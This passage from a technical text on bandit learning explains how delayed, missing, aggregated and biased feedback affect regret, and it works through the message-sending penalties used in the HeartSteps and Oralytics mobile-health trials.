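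Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, study the easiest version, in which every response comes with a note of the round it belongs to. Their method wraps around any ordinary bandit algorithm and keeps a queue of unused responses for each action:

1. Ask the ordinary algorithm which action it would take next.
2. If that action's queue contains a response, give it to the algorithm and return to step 1.
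3. If the queue is empty, take the action for real, and keep taking it until a response to it arrives.

The ordinary algorithm then runs as if nothing were late. This works because i.i.d. rewards are interchangeable, so any response to a walking suggestion is as good as any other. Let $\Delta_i$ be the average reward lost by choosing action $i$ instead of the best one, and let $G_i$ be the largest number of responses to it that are ever outstanding at once. The expected regret is at most

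$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G_i].$$

In the forty-user app, a one-week delay leaves up to 1,400 responses outstanding. If two of the three options each earn 0.1 less than the best, the delay adds at most 280 to the regret, however long the study runs.

Delay increases regret much more if rewards can change arbitrarily, because old responses are no longer interchangeable with new ones. Joulani and colleagues rotate among many copies of the algorithm, so that each copy receives the response to its last choice before it chooses again. A week's delay requires 1,401 copies, which raises a regret bound of $\sqrt{T}$ over 18,000 rounds from 134 to about 5,000.

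Returning users fall somewhere between these cases, because their moods and tastes drift, but not arbitrarily. The queue also suits them badly because, with a week's delay, step 3 sends everyone only the algorithm's first choice for a week.

Alternating between actions is kinder to users and often better for learning. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with $K$ actions, a fixed delay of $d$ rounds can add regret of order $Kd$ to UCB. UCB keeps choosing whichever action looks best, and feedback may take $d$ rounds to reveal each mistake. Successive elimination rotates through every action that could still be the best, and the delay adds only about $d$ to its regret. In a simulation with 20 actions, it did better than UCB once the delay reached about 200 rounds.

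The bound also holds when some responses never arrive. If 60% of people answer within a day and the rest never do, the regret bound is about $1/0.6$ times the ordinary one, plus a term for the one-day delay. This assumes that whether and when people answer is unrelated to how much they liked the message.

### When silence could mean "no" or "not yet"

An advertiser learns about a sale when it happens but is never told that a sale will not happen. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which only 35% of sales came within an hour of the advert and about 13% came more than two weeks later. A queue does not work here because it would contain only sales, and every advert would appear to succeed every time.

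Vernade and colleagues instead divide the sales so far by the number of adverts that have had time to produce one. If $D$ is the delay before a sale, the estimated sales rate at time $t$ is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{sales observed so far}}{\sum_s P(D \le t-s)},$$

where the sum runs over the times $s$ at which the learner showed the advert. Suppose 2,000 showings of advert A an hour ago have led to 7 sales, and 2,000 showings of advert B two weeks ago have led to 14. B's raw rate is twice as high. After the correction, A's rate is $7/700 = 1.0\%$ and B's is $14/1{,}740 = 0.8\%$, so A looks better.

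If the learner can observe a sale however late it comes, the best achievable regret grows with $\log T$, as it does without delays. If it stops watching for a sale after a fixed period, the problem becomes as hard as one in which every sales rate is multiplied by the share of sales that arrive within that period. The method assumes that delays follow the same distribution for every advert and that the designer knows this distribution.

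The correction doesn't work for ratings. Someone who never responds to an advert hasn't bought the product, but someone who never rates a walking suggestion may have liked it or hated it.

### When satisfied people answer sooner

If people who like a message answer faster than people who don't, the average of the ratings received so far is too high. If this pattern is the same for every message and the app sent them all at the same times, averages of like-or-dislike ratings are too high for every message but still rank the messages correctly. The ranking can be wrong when response patterns differ between messages, as in this example.

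| Message | Sent | Replies | Likes | Average of replies | If silent people disliked it | If silent people liked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 100 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Stretch | 100 | 90 | 72 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Lancewicki and colleagues' algorithm uses the last two columns. It drops a message only if that message's most favourable estimate, plus the usual margin for noise, is below another message's least favourable estimate minus the other message's margin. Here it would keep both messages.

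One experiment used three actions over 60,000 rounds. Good results from the best action and bad results from the others arrived 5,000 rounds late, so the best action looked worse than the others at first. Ordinary successive elimination permanently discarded it. UCB initially chose the worse actions more often and never made up the loss. The new algorithm had lower regret.

Because of this caution, the learner needs almost all the responses. Up to a factor of $\log K$, the added regret is proportional to the time by which a share $1-\Delta/4$ of the responses has arrived. With a gap of $\Delta = 0.2$ between two messages, that share is 95%. If one person in ten never answers, the share never reaches 95% and the bound gives no guarantee.

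Some of the regret caused by missing feedback is unavoidable. Suppose an app suggests either a walk or a stretch, one recipient in five never answers whichever message it sends, and the answers are equally good for both. The silent people may all have liked the walk and disliked the stretch, or the reverse. The data would be identical in both cases, but a different message would be better, by 0.2. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, uses this kind of example to prove that no learner can guarantee low regret once the share of missing answers is as large as the gap between the messages.

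Below that limit, Han's own algorithm needs no responses to the best action, which settles a question Lancewicki and colleagues left open. It counts every missing response as a success, so silence from satisfied people does no harm. An app whose unhappy users complain promptly is therefore easier to learn from than one whose happy users answer first. The proof doesn't help in a small study, though, because one term in the bound has a constant of 18,473, more than the total number of rounds in the forty-user app.

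### Totals without labels

Feedback sometimes arrives as a total, such as a day's steps, with no record of which suggestion prompted them. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) study this problem in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, where the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. Like mini-batching, their algorithm repeats each action in a long run and averages the rewards that arrive. It then drops any action that is clearly worse than the best and repeats the remaining actions in longer runs. Some versions also play one of the remaining actions for a while between phases and discard the rewards that arrive then, so that late rewards from a dropped action do not affect the next comparison.

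Rewards from the previous action leak into the start of each run, and some of the run's own rewards arrive after it ends. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this changes the run's expected total by at most the average delay. A long enough run makes the error in the average small. The regret is of order

$$\sqrt{KT\log K} + K\,\mathbb{E}[D]\log T,$$

which is nearly as good as with labels, but the designer must know the average delay or an upper limit on it. In simulations of 250,000 rounds with two actions, regret settled at a constant multiple of the queue method's.

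The runs are too long for one returning user. If responses take an average of two days, or ten decision points, keeping the error below 0.05 requires sending the same message for a run of 200 decision points, or 40 days.

### Several messages before the first response

These models assume that each action has its own reward, even when the learner can't match rewards to actions. But a returning user may give one response to everything that has happened recently. The forty-user app, for example, can send one person 35 messages between two weekly questionnaires. Pike-Burke and colleagues mention the same problem in medicine, where a patient's health changes after several treatments and nobody knows which one caused it. Labelling each rating with the message it refers to doesn't fully solve the problem, because when Ana rates Tuesday's message on Friday, Thursday's message may also affect her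 rating.

Suppose the app makes two choices a day and asks for a score in the evening. The score is 4 on a day without messages, a walking suggestion adds 3, and a stretching suggestion adds 1. To avoid boring people, the app never sends two walking suggestions on the same day. It has collected ten days of each kind:

| Morning | Afternoon | Evening score | Latest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Stretch | 8 | Stretch |
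| Nothing | Walk | 7 | Walk |
| Nothing | Nothing | 4 | None |

A learner that credits the whole score to the latest message estimates the value of stretching at 8 and walking at 7, so it will favor stretching, although walking adds three times as much. Stretching is credited with the effect of the walks that came before it, and more days of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty in the learner's estimates without correcting them.

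Estimating the effects of all the day's messages together solves the problem in this case. The third row gives the baseline of 4, the second then gives 3 for walking, and the first gives 1 for stretching. This works only if the app varies its combinations enough and the effects add up. If a morning walk makes an afternoon stretch less welcome, the model needs a term for that interaction.

Randomising the two choices independently would also keep the ranking correct. If each choice is equally likely to be a walk or a stretch, days ending with a walk average 9 and days ending with a stretch average 7. The difference of 2 is correct because both groups have, on average, the same mix of morning messages.

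### Predicting slow outcomes from early ones

Sometimes the outcome itself takes weeks. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to two months later, but waiting 60 days for results would leave it with no data on a new show until then. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) use each day's listening as it arrives. Their model treats a listener's 60 days as a set of correlated outcomes and learns the correlations from older shows. If shows with a good first week have usually had a good eighth week, a good first week raises the estimate for the eighth. The learner then chooses by Thompson sampling, with more uncertainty about days it has not yet seen.

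Their bound on expected regret per recommendation on day $t$ is, apart from a small rounding error,

$$e^{-V_t}\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2K\log K}{\sigma^2/s^2 + N_t}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of shows, $\sigma$ is the spread among listeners to one show, and $s$ is the spread between shows. $N_t$ is the number of listeners whose 60 days are complete, and $V_t$ measures how much early listening reveals about a show's true average (their mutual information). For the first two months $N_t$ is zero, so recruiting more listeners reduces the bound only by raising $V_t$, and a $V_t$ of 0.69 halves the bound.

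The researchers fitted the model to 200 older shows and simulated recommendations with real listening records from 200 newer ones. The model's regret was only slightly higher than that of a learner that saw the results for all 60 days without delay. A learner that maximised the share of people returning on the second day did badly, and its regret kept growing throughout. (In tests of an earlier version, *Impatient Bandits* (2023), a learner using that signal did about as well as the full method for the first month.) When the researchers replaced the correlations learned from older shows with an uninformative starting point, the model lost its advantage over waiting for complete outcomes.

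Spotify then ran a two-month test with hundreds of millions of users. The control version learned only from completed 60-day records. For recently released shows, the new version produced nearly 30% more first listens per recommendation seen and over 50% more days of listening in the following 60 days. Across all shows, days of listening rose by 7% and first listens fell slightly. Neither version explored deliberately, so the test is strong evidence for the predictions but not for the bandit.

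The theory also assumes that each user appears only once and that the outcome depends on a single recommendation. The forty-user app violates both assumptions, and it has only a few messages to learn from, while Spotify had hundreds of older shows.

In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) use the slow outcome to choose between whole policies. Their method uses plentiful fast feedback, such as clicks, to train a family of policies. These policies differ in one setting, such as how strongly they promote certain items. The method then uses scarce slow feedback, such as whether people return next week, to select the setting for each type of user. It credits the week's outcome to the policy that ran all week, so it doesn't have to divide the credit between individual actions. In a numerical example where fast feedback determines 49 of a policy's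 50 parameters, the method needs about 98% less slow feedback.

The researchers tested it in three simulations:

- In five-turn conversations with a chatbot, slow feedback set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for each type of user. This gave higher satisfaction with the whole conversation than optimising the score for each reply.
- In a restaurant recommender with 1,500 simulated training users and 300 test users, it set how varied the suggestions were. Long-term reward was close to the best possible, with little loss of relevance.
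- In a video recommender built on data from 7,829 training users and 1,174 test users, it chose which group of videos to promote. More people returned, at the cost of some clicks.

In the two recommender tests, the researchers gave users long-term preferences that differed from what fast feedback rewarded, so a method that used slow feedback had an obvious advantage. The tests also assume i.i.d. contexts, but when the same users return, boredom from one week's policy could carry over and lower the next policy's score.

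### When an early signal misleads

An early signal leads to the wrong choice when the action that scores highest on it does not have the best slow outcome. This can happen even when the two are strongly correlated among individual people. Suppose half the listeners to a daily news podcast return the next day. Those who do go on to listen on 8 days on average and the rest on 2, for an overall average of 5. Only 20% of listeners to a weekly podcast return the next day, but those who do go on to listen on 12 days on average and the rest on 7, for an overall average of 8. For both shows, people who return the next day listen more, yet choosing by next-day returns would pick the daily podcast, which has the lower overall average.

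A model like Spotify's can learn that weekly shows start slowly if the older shows include enough weekly ones. Its predictions will still be wrong if a new action's early results relate to its later ones differently than they did for past actions. HeartSteps may contain an example, because the stretching suggestions were stronger at first but faded sooner. A learner that judged by the first few days would have favoured them.

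## Charging each action for its later effects: two health trials

A learner can predict an action's delayed outcome and still miss how that action affects the outcomes of later actions. An MDP learner could account for both, but it needs more data than one person can provide. As a compromise, HeartSteps and Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, keep a bandit's small model of the immediate reward but penalize each message for the harm it will probably do later.

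### Deriving the penalty

In an MDP, the Bellman equation splits the value of an action into the immediate reward and the value of what follows:

$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $V(s')$ is the total reward the best policy would collect from $s'$ onward. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to rewards further ahead.

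Suppose the app can either send a suggestion ($a=1$) or stay silent ($a=0$). Sending is better if $q(s,1)$ exceeds $q(s,0)$, which means

$$r(s,1) - r(s,0) > \eta(s), \qquad \eta(s) = \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,1\big]\Big).$$

The left side is the immediate effect of a suggestion, which a bandit already estimates. The penalty $\eta$ is the future reward that the app loses by sending the suggestion. If a suggestion adds 50 steps now but reduces later steps by 80, $\eta$ is 80 (without discounting) and the app should not send it.

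An ordinary bandit in effect sets $\eta$ to zero. A bandit with exact values for both sides would make the same choices as the best MDP policy, so the remaining problem is estimating $\eta$.

### Why a rough estimate can beat a full model

HeartSteps V2, the second HeartSteps trial, had five decision times a day for 90 days, or 450 per person. Suppose the app sends a suggestion half the time, and each reward has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimated immediate effect then has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{450}$, or about $0.09\sigma$. An estimate of the effect on the total of the next 20 rewards, which cover four days, includes the noise from all 20, so its standard error is about $0.42\sigma$.

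Suppose a suggestion raises the next reward by $0.2\sigma$ and lowers each of the 20 after it by $0.01\sigma$. The gain and the loss cancel, so the suggestion is worthless. After 90 days, the learner could barely detect the gain, and the loss would be only half a standard error from zero.

Liao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A bandit that ignores later effects learns quickly but is biased towards sending too many messages. A full MDP learner can correct the bias, but its estimates are noisier, and they get worse as the planning horizon grows.

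There are also practical reasons to keep the algorithm simple. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers can't easily change an algorithm once a clinical trial has begun. It must update on time every day without anyone adjusting it, and they think bandits do this more reliably than MDP learners.

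### The dosage model in HeartSteps V2

HeartSteps V2 was for people with mildly raised blood pressure. The reward was the logarithm of the step count over the 30 minutes after each decision. To estimate the penalty, the designers reduced a person's whole history of messages to the dosage variable from their analysis of the first trial,

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \mathbf{1}\{\text{the app sent any suggestion since time } t\}.$$

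"Any suggestion" includes a second kind of message, which the app sometimes sends to people who have been sitting still. If the app sends a message in every interval, dosage approaches $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. Without further messages, dosage halves in about 13.5 decision times, or 2.7 days.

The algorithm then treats each person as a simple MDP in which only dosage carries over from one decision to the next. It assumes that context and availability are drawn afresh each time, regardless of the app's earlier actions. Sending a suggestion moves dosage from $x$ to $0.95x + 1$. If the app sends no suggestion, there is a 20% chance of a sitting message, which has the same effect, and otherwise dosage falls to $0.95x$.

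The designers know these rules for how the state changes, so the algorithm only has to learn how rewards depend on dosage, which its regression for the immediate reward already estimates. Every night, it updates that regression, solves the Bellman equation for the simplified MDP, and blends the result with an estimate from the first HeartSteps trial. This gives a penalty $\eta(X)$ for each dosage level.

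For example, suppose each unit of dosage lowers every later reward by $c$. Sending a suggestion instead of staying silent raises the next dosage by 0.8 on average, because a sitting message might have followed the silence anyway. The difference then shrinks by 5% at each decision. If later decisions stay the same, the total loss is $0.8c/0.05 = 16c$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value that the designers' tuning procedure selected in simulation, the penalty is only

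$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8\,c}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 5c,$$

which is less than a third of the harm. Steps next week are presumably as good for someone's health as steps today. The discount makes the estimate less noisy, but it also leaves the algorithm with some of the ordinary bandit's bias towards sending too much.

The app chooses by Thompson sampling with the penalty as a threshold. It sends a suggestion with probability

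$$\Pr\big(\text{immediate effect} > \eta(X_t)\big),$$

calculated from the posterior and then limited to between 0.1 and 0.8. If the posterior for the effect has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability without a penalty is 0.93, which the limit reduces to 0.8. A penalty of 0.2 lowers it to 0.69, and a penalty of 0.4 lowers it to 0.31.

The limits keep enough randomness for later analysis, but they restrict how much rest the app can give. For someone who is always available, the minimum probability and the sitting messages together produce an average dosage of about 5.6. At the maximum probability, the average is about 16.8.

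Even without a penalty, a bandit eventually sends less to someone who stops responding. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for the separate year-long trial HeartSteps II, describes this as giving the person a break. The penalty is meant to act before the response falls.

### Simulations and the eight-person pilot

Liao and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated versions of the 37 people from the first trial. They used two thirds of the people to set the prior and tune the algorithm, tested it on the remaining third, and rotated the groups until they had tested it on everyone. They extended each person's 42 days of records to 90 by repeating randomly chosen stretches, and ran each simulation 96 times.

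The algorithm earned more total reward than ordinary Thompson sampling for 29 of the 37 people. The average gain was about 30 units of log steps over 450 decisions, or roughly 7% more steps per half-hour.

This comparison doesn't isolate the penalty, because ordinary Thompson sampling also lacked action-centring. The tuning results suggest that the penalty itself helped in these simulations, since all three rounds selected 0.9 for $\gamma$ even though the candidate values included zero, which removes the penalty. But the simulated people responded to dosage in the way the algorithm assumed, and the effects were estimated from the first trial, where dosage was partly a proxy for time in the study.

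The pilot began in June 2019. Eight people wore an activity tracker for a week without suggestions and then used the app. Seven of the eight walked more in the half-hours after decision times than they had in the first week, and the average increase for all eight was 125 steps per half-hour. The pilot had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the suggestions, the rest of the app, or enthusiasm for a new study.

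Two participants' records revealed problems with the algorithm. One person's estimated response fell below zero, but the app kept sending suggestions with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. Liao and colleagues thought this was probably too high for a three-month study that also included other kinds of messages.

Another participant responded strongly at first and received many suggestions. Their response began to weaken around 10 July, but the probability of sending did not start to fall until around 16 July. The researchers concluded that the penalty needed improvement because it lowered the probability by less than they wanted.

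The delay probably has two causes. The regression gives equal weight to every day since the start, so a few bad days have to outweigh weeks of good ones. The penalty also responds to boredom only through dosage, which levels off after about two weeks if the app keeps sending at the same rate. A person therefore has about the same dosage after six weeks of frequent suggestions as after two, even if they are much more tired of the suggestions.

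### Testing for personalisation in the completed trial

*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 91 users of the completed trial. The app sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 0.25 for a week before the algorithm took over. In the version it describes, the lower limit on the probability was 0.2 instead of 0.1, so even someone who gained nothing from suggestions would get about one a day if they were always available.

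For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, the algorithm's forecast of a suggestion's benefit, after subtracting the penalty, was on the same side of zero at least 90% of the time. This consistency could reflect learning, but it could also arise by luck because the algorithm chooses its own data. If the first few suggestions happen to go out before busy half-hours, the forecasts may stay too high for weeks.

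To see how often this would happen, the researchers used resampling:

1. Fit a reward model to each user's data, then set the effect of suggestions to zero.
2. Run the algorithm again in this artificial world 500 times, keeping the recorded contexts and noise but drawing new suggestions.
3. Count how many users have equally one-sided forecasts in each run.

About a fifth of the simulated trials had at least 18 such users, so the total alone is not convincing. The direction of the forecasts is much stronger evidence. In the real trial, 17 of the 18 users had consistently positive forecasts, and none of the 500 simulated trials had that many. The simulated trials had more users with consistently negative forecasts, probably because a suggestion with no benefit looks harmful after the algorithm subtracts the penalty.

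The algorithm also learned to treat contexts differently. For 39 of 60 users, the forecasts consistently depended on whether the person's recent activity at that time of day had been steadier or more variable than usual. No simulated trial in which this feature made no difference produced as many such users. For most of the 39, suggestions seemed to work better when activity had been steady. Location also mattered for more users than chance would explain, but app use did not, although the designers had expected it to matter.

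The test rules out luck in which suggestions the algorithm sent as the explanation, and it supports the view that HeartSteps found people who benefited from the suggestions. It provides little evidence about whether people walked more than they would have if the algorithm had sent suggestions with a fixed probability. Every simulated run included the penalty, so we can't tell from the results how much it contributed.

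### Oralytics: a penalty inside the reward

Oralytics decides before each morning and evening brushing whether to send a prompt that encourages people to look after their teeth. An electric toothbrush measures brushing quality $Q$, which is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180.

Trella and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward before the bandit sees it. The algorithm learns from $R = Q - C$, where $C$ is zero if the app stays silent. If it sends a prompt,

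$$C = \xi_1\,\mathbf{1}\{\bar B > 111\}\,\mathbf{1}\{\bar A > 0.5\} + \xi_2\,\mathbf{1}\{\bar A > 0.8\}.$$

$\bar B$ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week, and $\bar A$ is the share of the past week's decisions that led to a prompt. Both weight recent decisions more heavily. The first term penalises prompting good brushers more than about half the time, because the designers expected them to get annoyed sooner. The second applies to anyone who receives a prompt more than about 80% of the time. The threshold of 111 seconds came from the median brushing time in an earlier study, and the designers chose the other two thresholds from their knowledge of the field.

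In 2022 the designers planned to set both weights, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, to 100, although they intended to review that choice before the trial. The table shows the penalty in seconds with those weights.

| Recent brushing quality | Prompts at 40% of decisions | At 60% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 120 seconds | 0 | 100 | 200 |

People in one of the earlier studies brushed for 78 seconds on average, so a penalty of 100 exceeds the reward from a typical session. The penalty nearly bans further prompts, but usually only for a short time. Someone who has had a prompt at every decision for a week falls below the 80% threshold after two decisions without a prompt, and below the 50% threshold after six, which takes three days.

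The bandit applies this rule only approximately, however. HeartSteps subtracts its penalty when it chooses an action, whereas Oralytics has to learn the penalty from its effect on the reward, using a model in which the benefit of a prompt changes linearly with $\bar A$. A straight line can't reproduce a sudden jump at 0.5. If $\bar A$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight-line fit to the first term alone would give a good brusher a penalty of about 42 seconds at $\bar A = 0.45$, where the formula gives none. The algorithm may therefore withhold prompts that the designers considered harmless.

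### Tuning without any data on prompts

The designers had data from two earlier brushing studies, but nobody in them had received a prompt. To choose the weights, they built a simulator from the records of 13 people and added made-up effects of prompts. They assumed that a prompt could never make the next brushing session worse.

They also had to invent a rule for habituation. When someone exceeded the limits on prompts, the simulator multiplied the effect of later prompts by 0.8, 0.5 or 0, depending on the version. A week later, it reduced the effect further if the person was still over the limits, and otherwise restored the full effect.

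The researchers simulated 100 trials for every pair of weights, each with 72 people and 140 decisions per person, and averaged the results. In all three versions, setting both weights to zero gave the worst results, for the average person and for people near the bottom of the range. The best weights were generally larger when habituation was stronger. With the mildest habituation, average brushing was best when $\xi_1$ was zero, because the benefit of extra prompts for good brushers outweighed the harm.

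The simulator used the same limits that trigger the penalty, so the simulations show that a penalty helps if people tire of prompts at exactly the limits the designers guessed. A more demanding test would change those limits in the simulator, or simulate people who never tire of prompts, to measure how much the app loses by withholding harmless prompts.

### The first Oralytics trial

The first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and recruited patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79 people enrolled for 70 days each. A fault in saving the data left 72 people for the analysis. All participants shared one policy, which the algorithm updated every Sunday using everyone's data.

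The designers chose a shared policy because they expected 140 decisions to be too few for learning about each person separately. They later tested this choice in a simulator built from the trial data. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the shared policy and 69.4 with separate policies. Over 500 simulated trials, this difference is too large to be chance, but it is too small to matter in practice. There was no reliable difference for people in the bottom quarter.

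Trella and colleagues also applied Ghosh and colleagues' resampling method to 16 combinations of circumstances. The algorithm learned that prompts were worth sending in the evening to people who had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It learned that prompts were not worth sending in the morning to people who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app. In both cases, the forecasts differed clearly from those in simulated trials where prompts had no effect.

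A third pattern was probably chance, though it looked like learning. Over the trial, the forecasts became steadily more favourable to morning prompts for people who brushed poorly, had received prompts 45% of the time and had not opened the app. But simulated trials with no effect produced very similar forecasts.

All these forecasts are of the reward after subtracting the penalty. A forecast could therefore be negative because a prompt's predicted burden was too high, even if the prompt would improve the next session.

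The way the app delivered prompts may also have weakened the penalty. Every morning, the system drew up a new 70-day schedule for each person, but the phone downloaded it only when the person opened the app. Because the schedules were so long, prompts continued during two server failures that each affected more than 20 people. But people who had stopped opening the app received prompts from an old schedule, which took no account of how they had been brushing since. A timely reduction in prompts might matter most for these people.

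Many prompts also came too late. The app set prompt times from the routines people described before the trial and never updated those times. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days when a participant both received a prompt and brushed, the person had already brushed when the prompt arrived. A late prompt can't improve the session it was meant for, though it can still annoy the person, so the algorithm's estimates mix the effect of prompts with the effect of their timing.

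### The second Oralytics trial

The second trial is mainly about timing. The algorithm predicts when each person will next brush and schedules the prompt before then, leaving a larger margin when the prediction is less certain. Gullapalli and colleagues report early results from 20 people who had finished by April 2026. In the half-days when people brushed, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing 58.8% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the times people had supplied.

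These results concern only timing, and the trial will not test the penalty. The app now sends a prompt with probability 0.5 at each decision, regardless of the person's recent history. About half the time, a good brusher will have received more prompts than the first trial's penalty was designed to allow.

*Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a registry listing on the website Tundra Space, gives a planned enrolment of 230 and a completion date of September 2027. All participants use the electric toothbrush and an app that records brushing. Only the intervention group receives coaching, which includes feedback, educational messages and prompts, so the comparison will measure the effect of the coaching as a whole.

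### Giving the penalty its own comparison group

The first Oralytics trial, like HeartSteps, was a micro-randomised trial. Its registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists a single group of participants. This design can show whether a message improves what a person does next. To learn whether the penalty helps, researchers would have to compare people whose algorithm includes it with people whose algorithm is identical except that it lacks the penalty.

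Comparing one HeartSteps trial with the next would not be a good substitute. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes three successive versions, v2 to v4. Each changed the algorithm or the protocol, so any difference in results could have several causes.

Some trials separate the effect of messages from the benefit of the algorithm that chooses them. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports on 7,711 people in four groups. The table shows how their average daily steps changed from the month before the study.

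| Group | Change in month 1 | Change in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | +390 | +289 |
| Random messages | +467 | +353 |
| Fixed messages | +440 | +354 |
| Learning algorithm | +676 | +490 |

In the first month, random messages added 77 steps a day over the control group, and the algorithm added 209 more than random messages did. By the second month, the algorithm's advantage over random messages had shrunk to 137 steps a day. Without a control group, a before-and-after comparison would have made the algorithm appear to add 676 steps a day, but the control group also increased by 390.

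LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app for people with high blood pressure, uses a smaller design that includes a comparison group for the algorithm. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*. One of the trial's two groups receives notifications in shops and restaurants, initially with a fixed probability of 80%. After two months, the researchers randomise this group again. Half continue as before, and the other half switch to a policy that learns when to send notifications. A trial of the penalty could compare two versions of one learning algorithm in the same way.

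Testing whether the penalty helps would take a large trial. In the exercise trial, people's average daily steps had a standard deviation of about 2,070. Detecting a difference of 137 steps between two groups with 80% power would take about 3,600 people in each group, although adjusting for their earlier steps would reduce that number. The penalty is only one part of an algorithm, so its benefit may well be smaller than 137 steps. HeartSteps V2 and the first Oralytics trial each enrolled fewer than 100 people.

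Switching the penalty on and off for the same person would remove most of the differences between people from the comparison, but the effects of one period would carry over into the next. In the dosage model, a suggestion takes about 12 days to lose 95% of its influence. Researchers would so have to discard nearly two weeks of data after every switch, and a 90-day trial would fit only about three month-long periods.

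Researchers could at least use the existing HeartSteps data to test the assumption behind the penalty. Because the app randomised suggestions with known probabilities, they can compare people's steps in the days after it sent a suggestion with their steps in the days after it did not. One person's 450 decisions are too few for this, but the data from all 91 people include about 41,000. Under the earlier assumptions about noise, pooling these would reduce the standard error for the effect on the next 20 rewards from $0.42\sigma$ to about $0.04\sigma$. A later loss of $0.2\sigma$, enough to cancel the immediate benefit in the earlier example, would then be easy to detect.

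## When ratings misreport experience

The HeartSteps and Oralytics trials measured behaviour with a wristband and a toothbrush. When an app asks people for scores instead, their scores can change while their experience stays the same. They may copy what others have said, compare a message with the previous one, or judge the app by how well it has done lately. A separate baseline can correct for someone who is always harsh, like Ana, but not for errors that depend on what came before.

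### Ratings that follow the crowd

Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, study a platform that shows each item's past ratings to the next user. An item of quality $\theta$ gives a user a good experience with probability $\theta$. The user then reports the experience as good or bad, and the learner sees only the report. Regret is calculated from users' actual experiences rather than their reports.

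In the first of their two models, the chance of a positive report depends on the item's quality and on $\rho$, the share of positive reports so far. A simple version is

$$P(\text{positive}) = w\theta + (1-w)\rho,$$

where $w$ is the weight people give their own experience. The average can settle only at a value that reproduces itself, so $\rho = w\theta + (1-w)\rho$. This gives $\rho = \theta$ for any $w$ above zero. If early luck pushes the average too high, new reports are on average a little lower and gradually bring it back.

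The correction can be slow. Suppose $w$ is 0.25, the true quality is 0.6 and the first report is positive. The expected average is still 0.74 after 100 reports and 0.64 after 10,000. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many reports, compared with four times as many if people ignore the crowd.

Tang and Ho adapt UCB to this model by widening its confidence intervals. If people give their own experience at least half the weight in their ratings, regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, about the same as with honest reports. With a smaller weight, learning is still possible but takes longer. The designer has to know how strongly people follow the crowd, which Tang and Ho suggest measuring through market research or behavioural experiments.

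### When the pull of past ratings grows

In the second model, people treat each past rating as one piece of evidence and their own experience as $m$ pieces. After $n$ ratings, the chance of a positive report is

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{m\theta + n\rho}{m+n}.$$

This works like drawing balls from an urn. With $m = 4$ and a true quality of 0.6, the urn starts with 2.4 white balls and 1.6 black ones (the counts need not be whole numbers). Each user draws a ball, reports a good experience if it is white, and returns it with another of the same colour. The first report is positive with probability 0.6. A positive first report raises the probability that the second is positive to $3.4/5 = 0.68$, and a negative one lowers it to $2.4/5 = 0.48$. After 96 reports, the next user's own experience has only 4% of the weight in their report, so later users do little to correct misleading early reports.

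The average still converges, but to a random value. Tang and Ho prove that this value follows a $\text{Beta}(m\theta,\, m(1-\theta))$ distribution. In the example this is Beta(2.4, 1.6), with mean 0.6 and standard deviation about 0.22. The long-run average for an item of quality 0.5 follows Beta(2, 2), which has a similar spread. Even with unlimited ratings of both items, the worse one ends up with the higher average about 37% of the time.

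The variance of this distribution is $\theta(1-\theta)/(m+1)$, the same as for an average of $m+1$ independent, honest ratings. With $m = 4$, the average of an unlimited number of ratings is therefore no more precise than the average of five honest ones.

| Weight of own experience ($m$) | Honest ratings that give the same precision | Standard deviation at quality 0.6 | Chance that an item of quality 0.5 finishes ahead |
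|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.22 | 37% |
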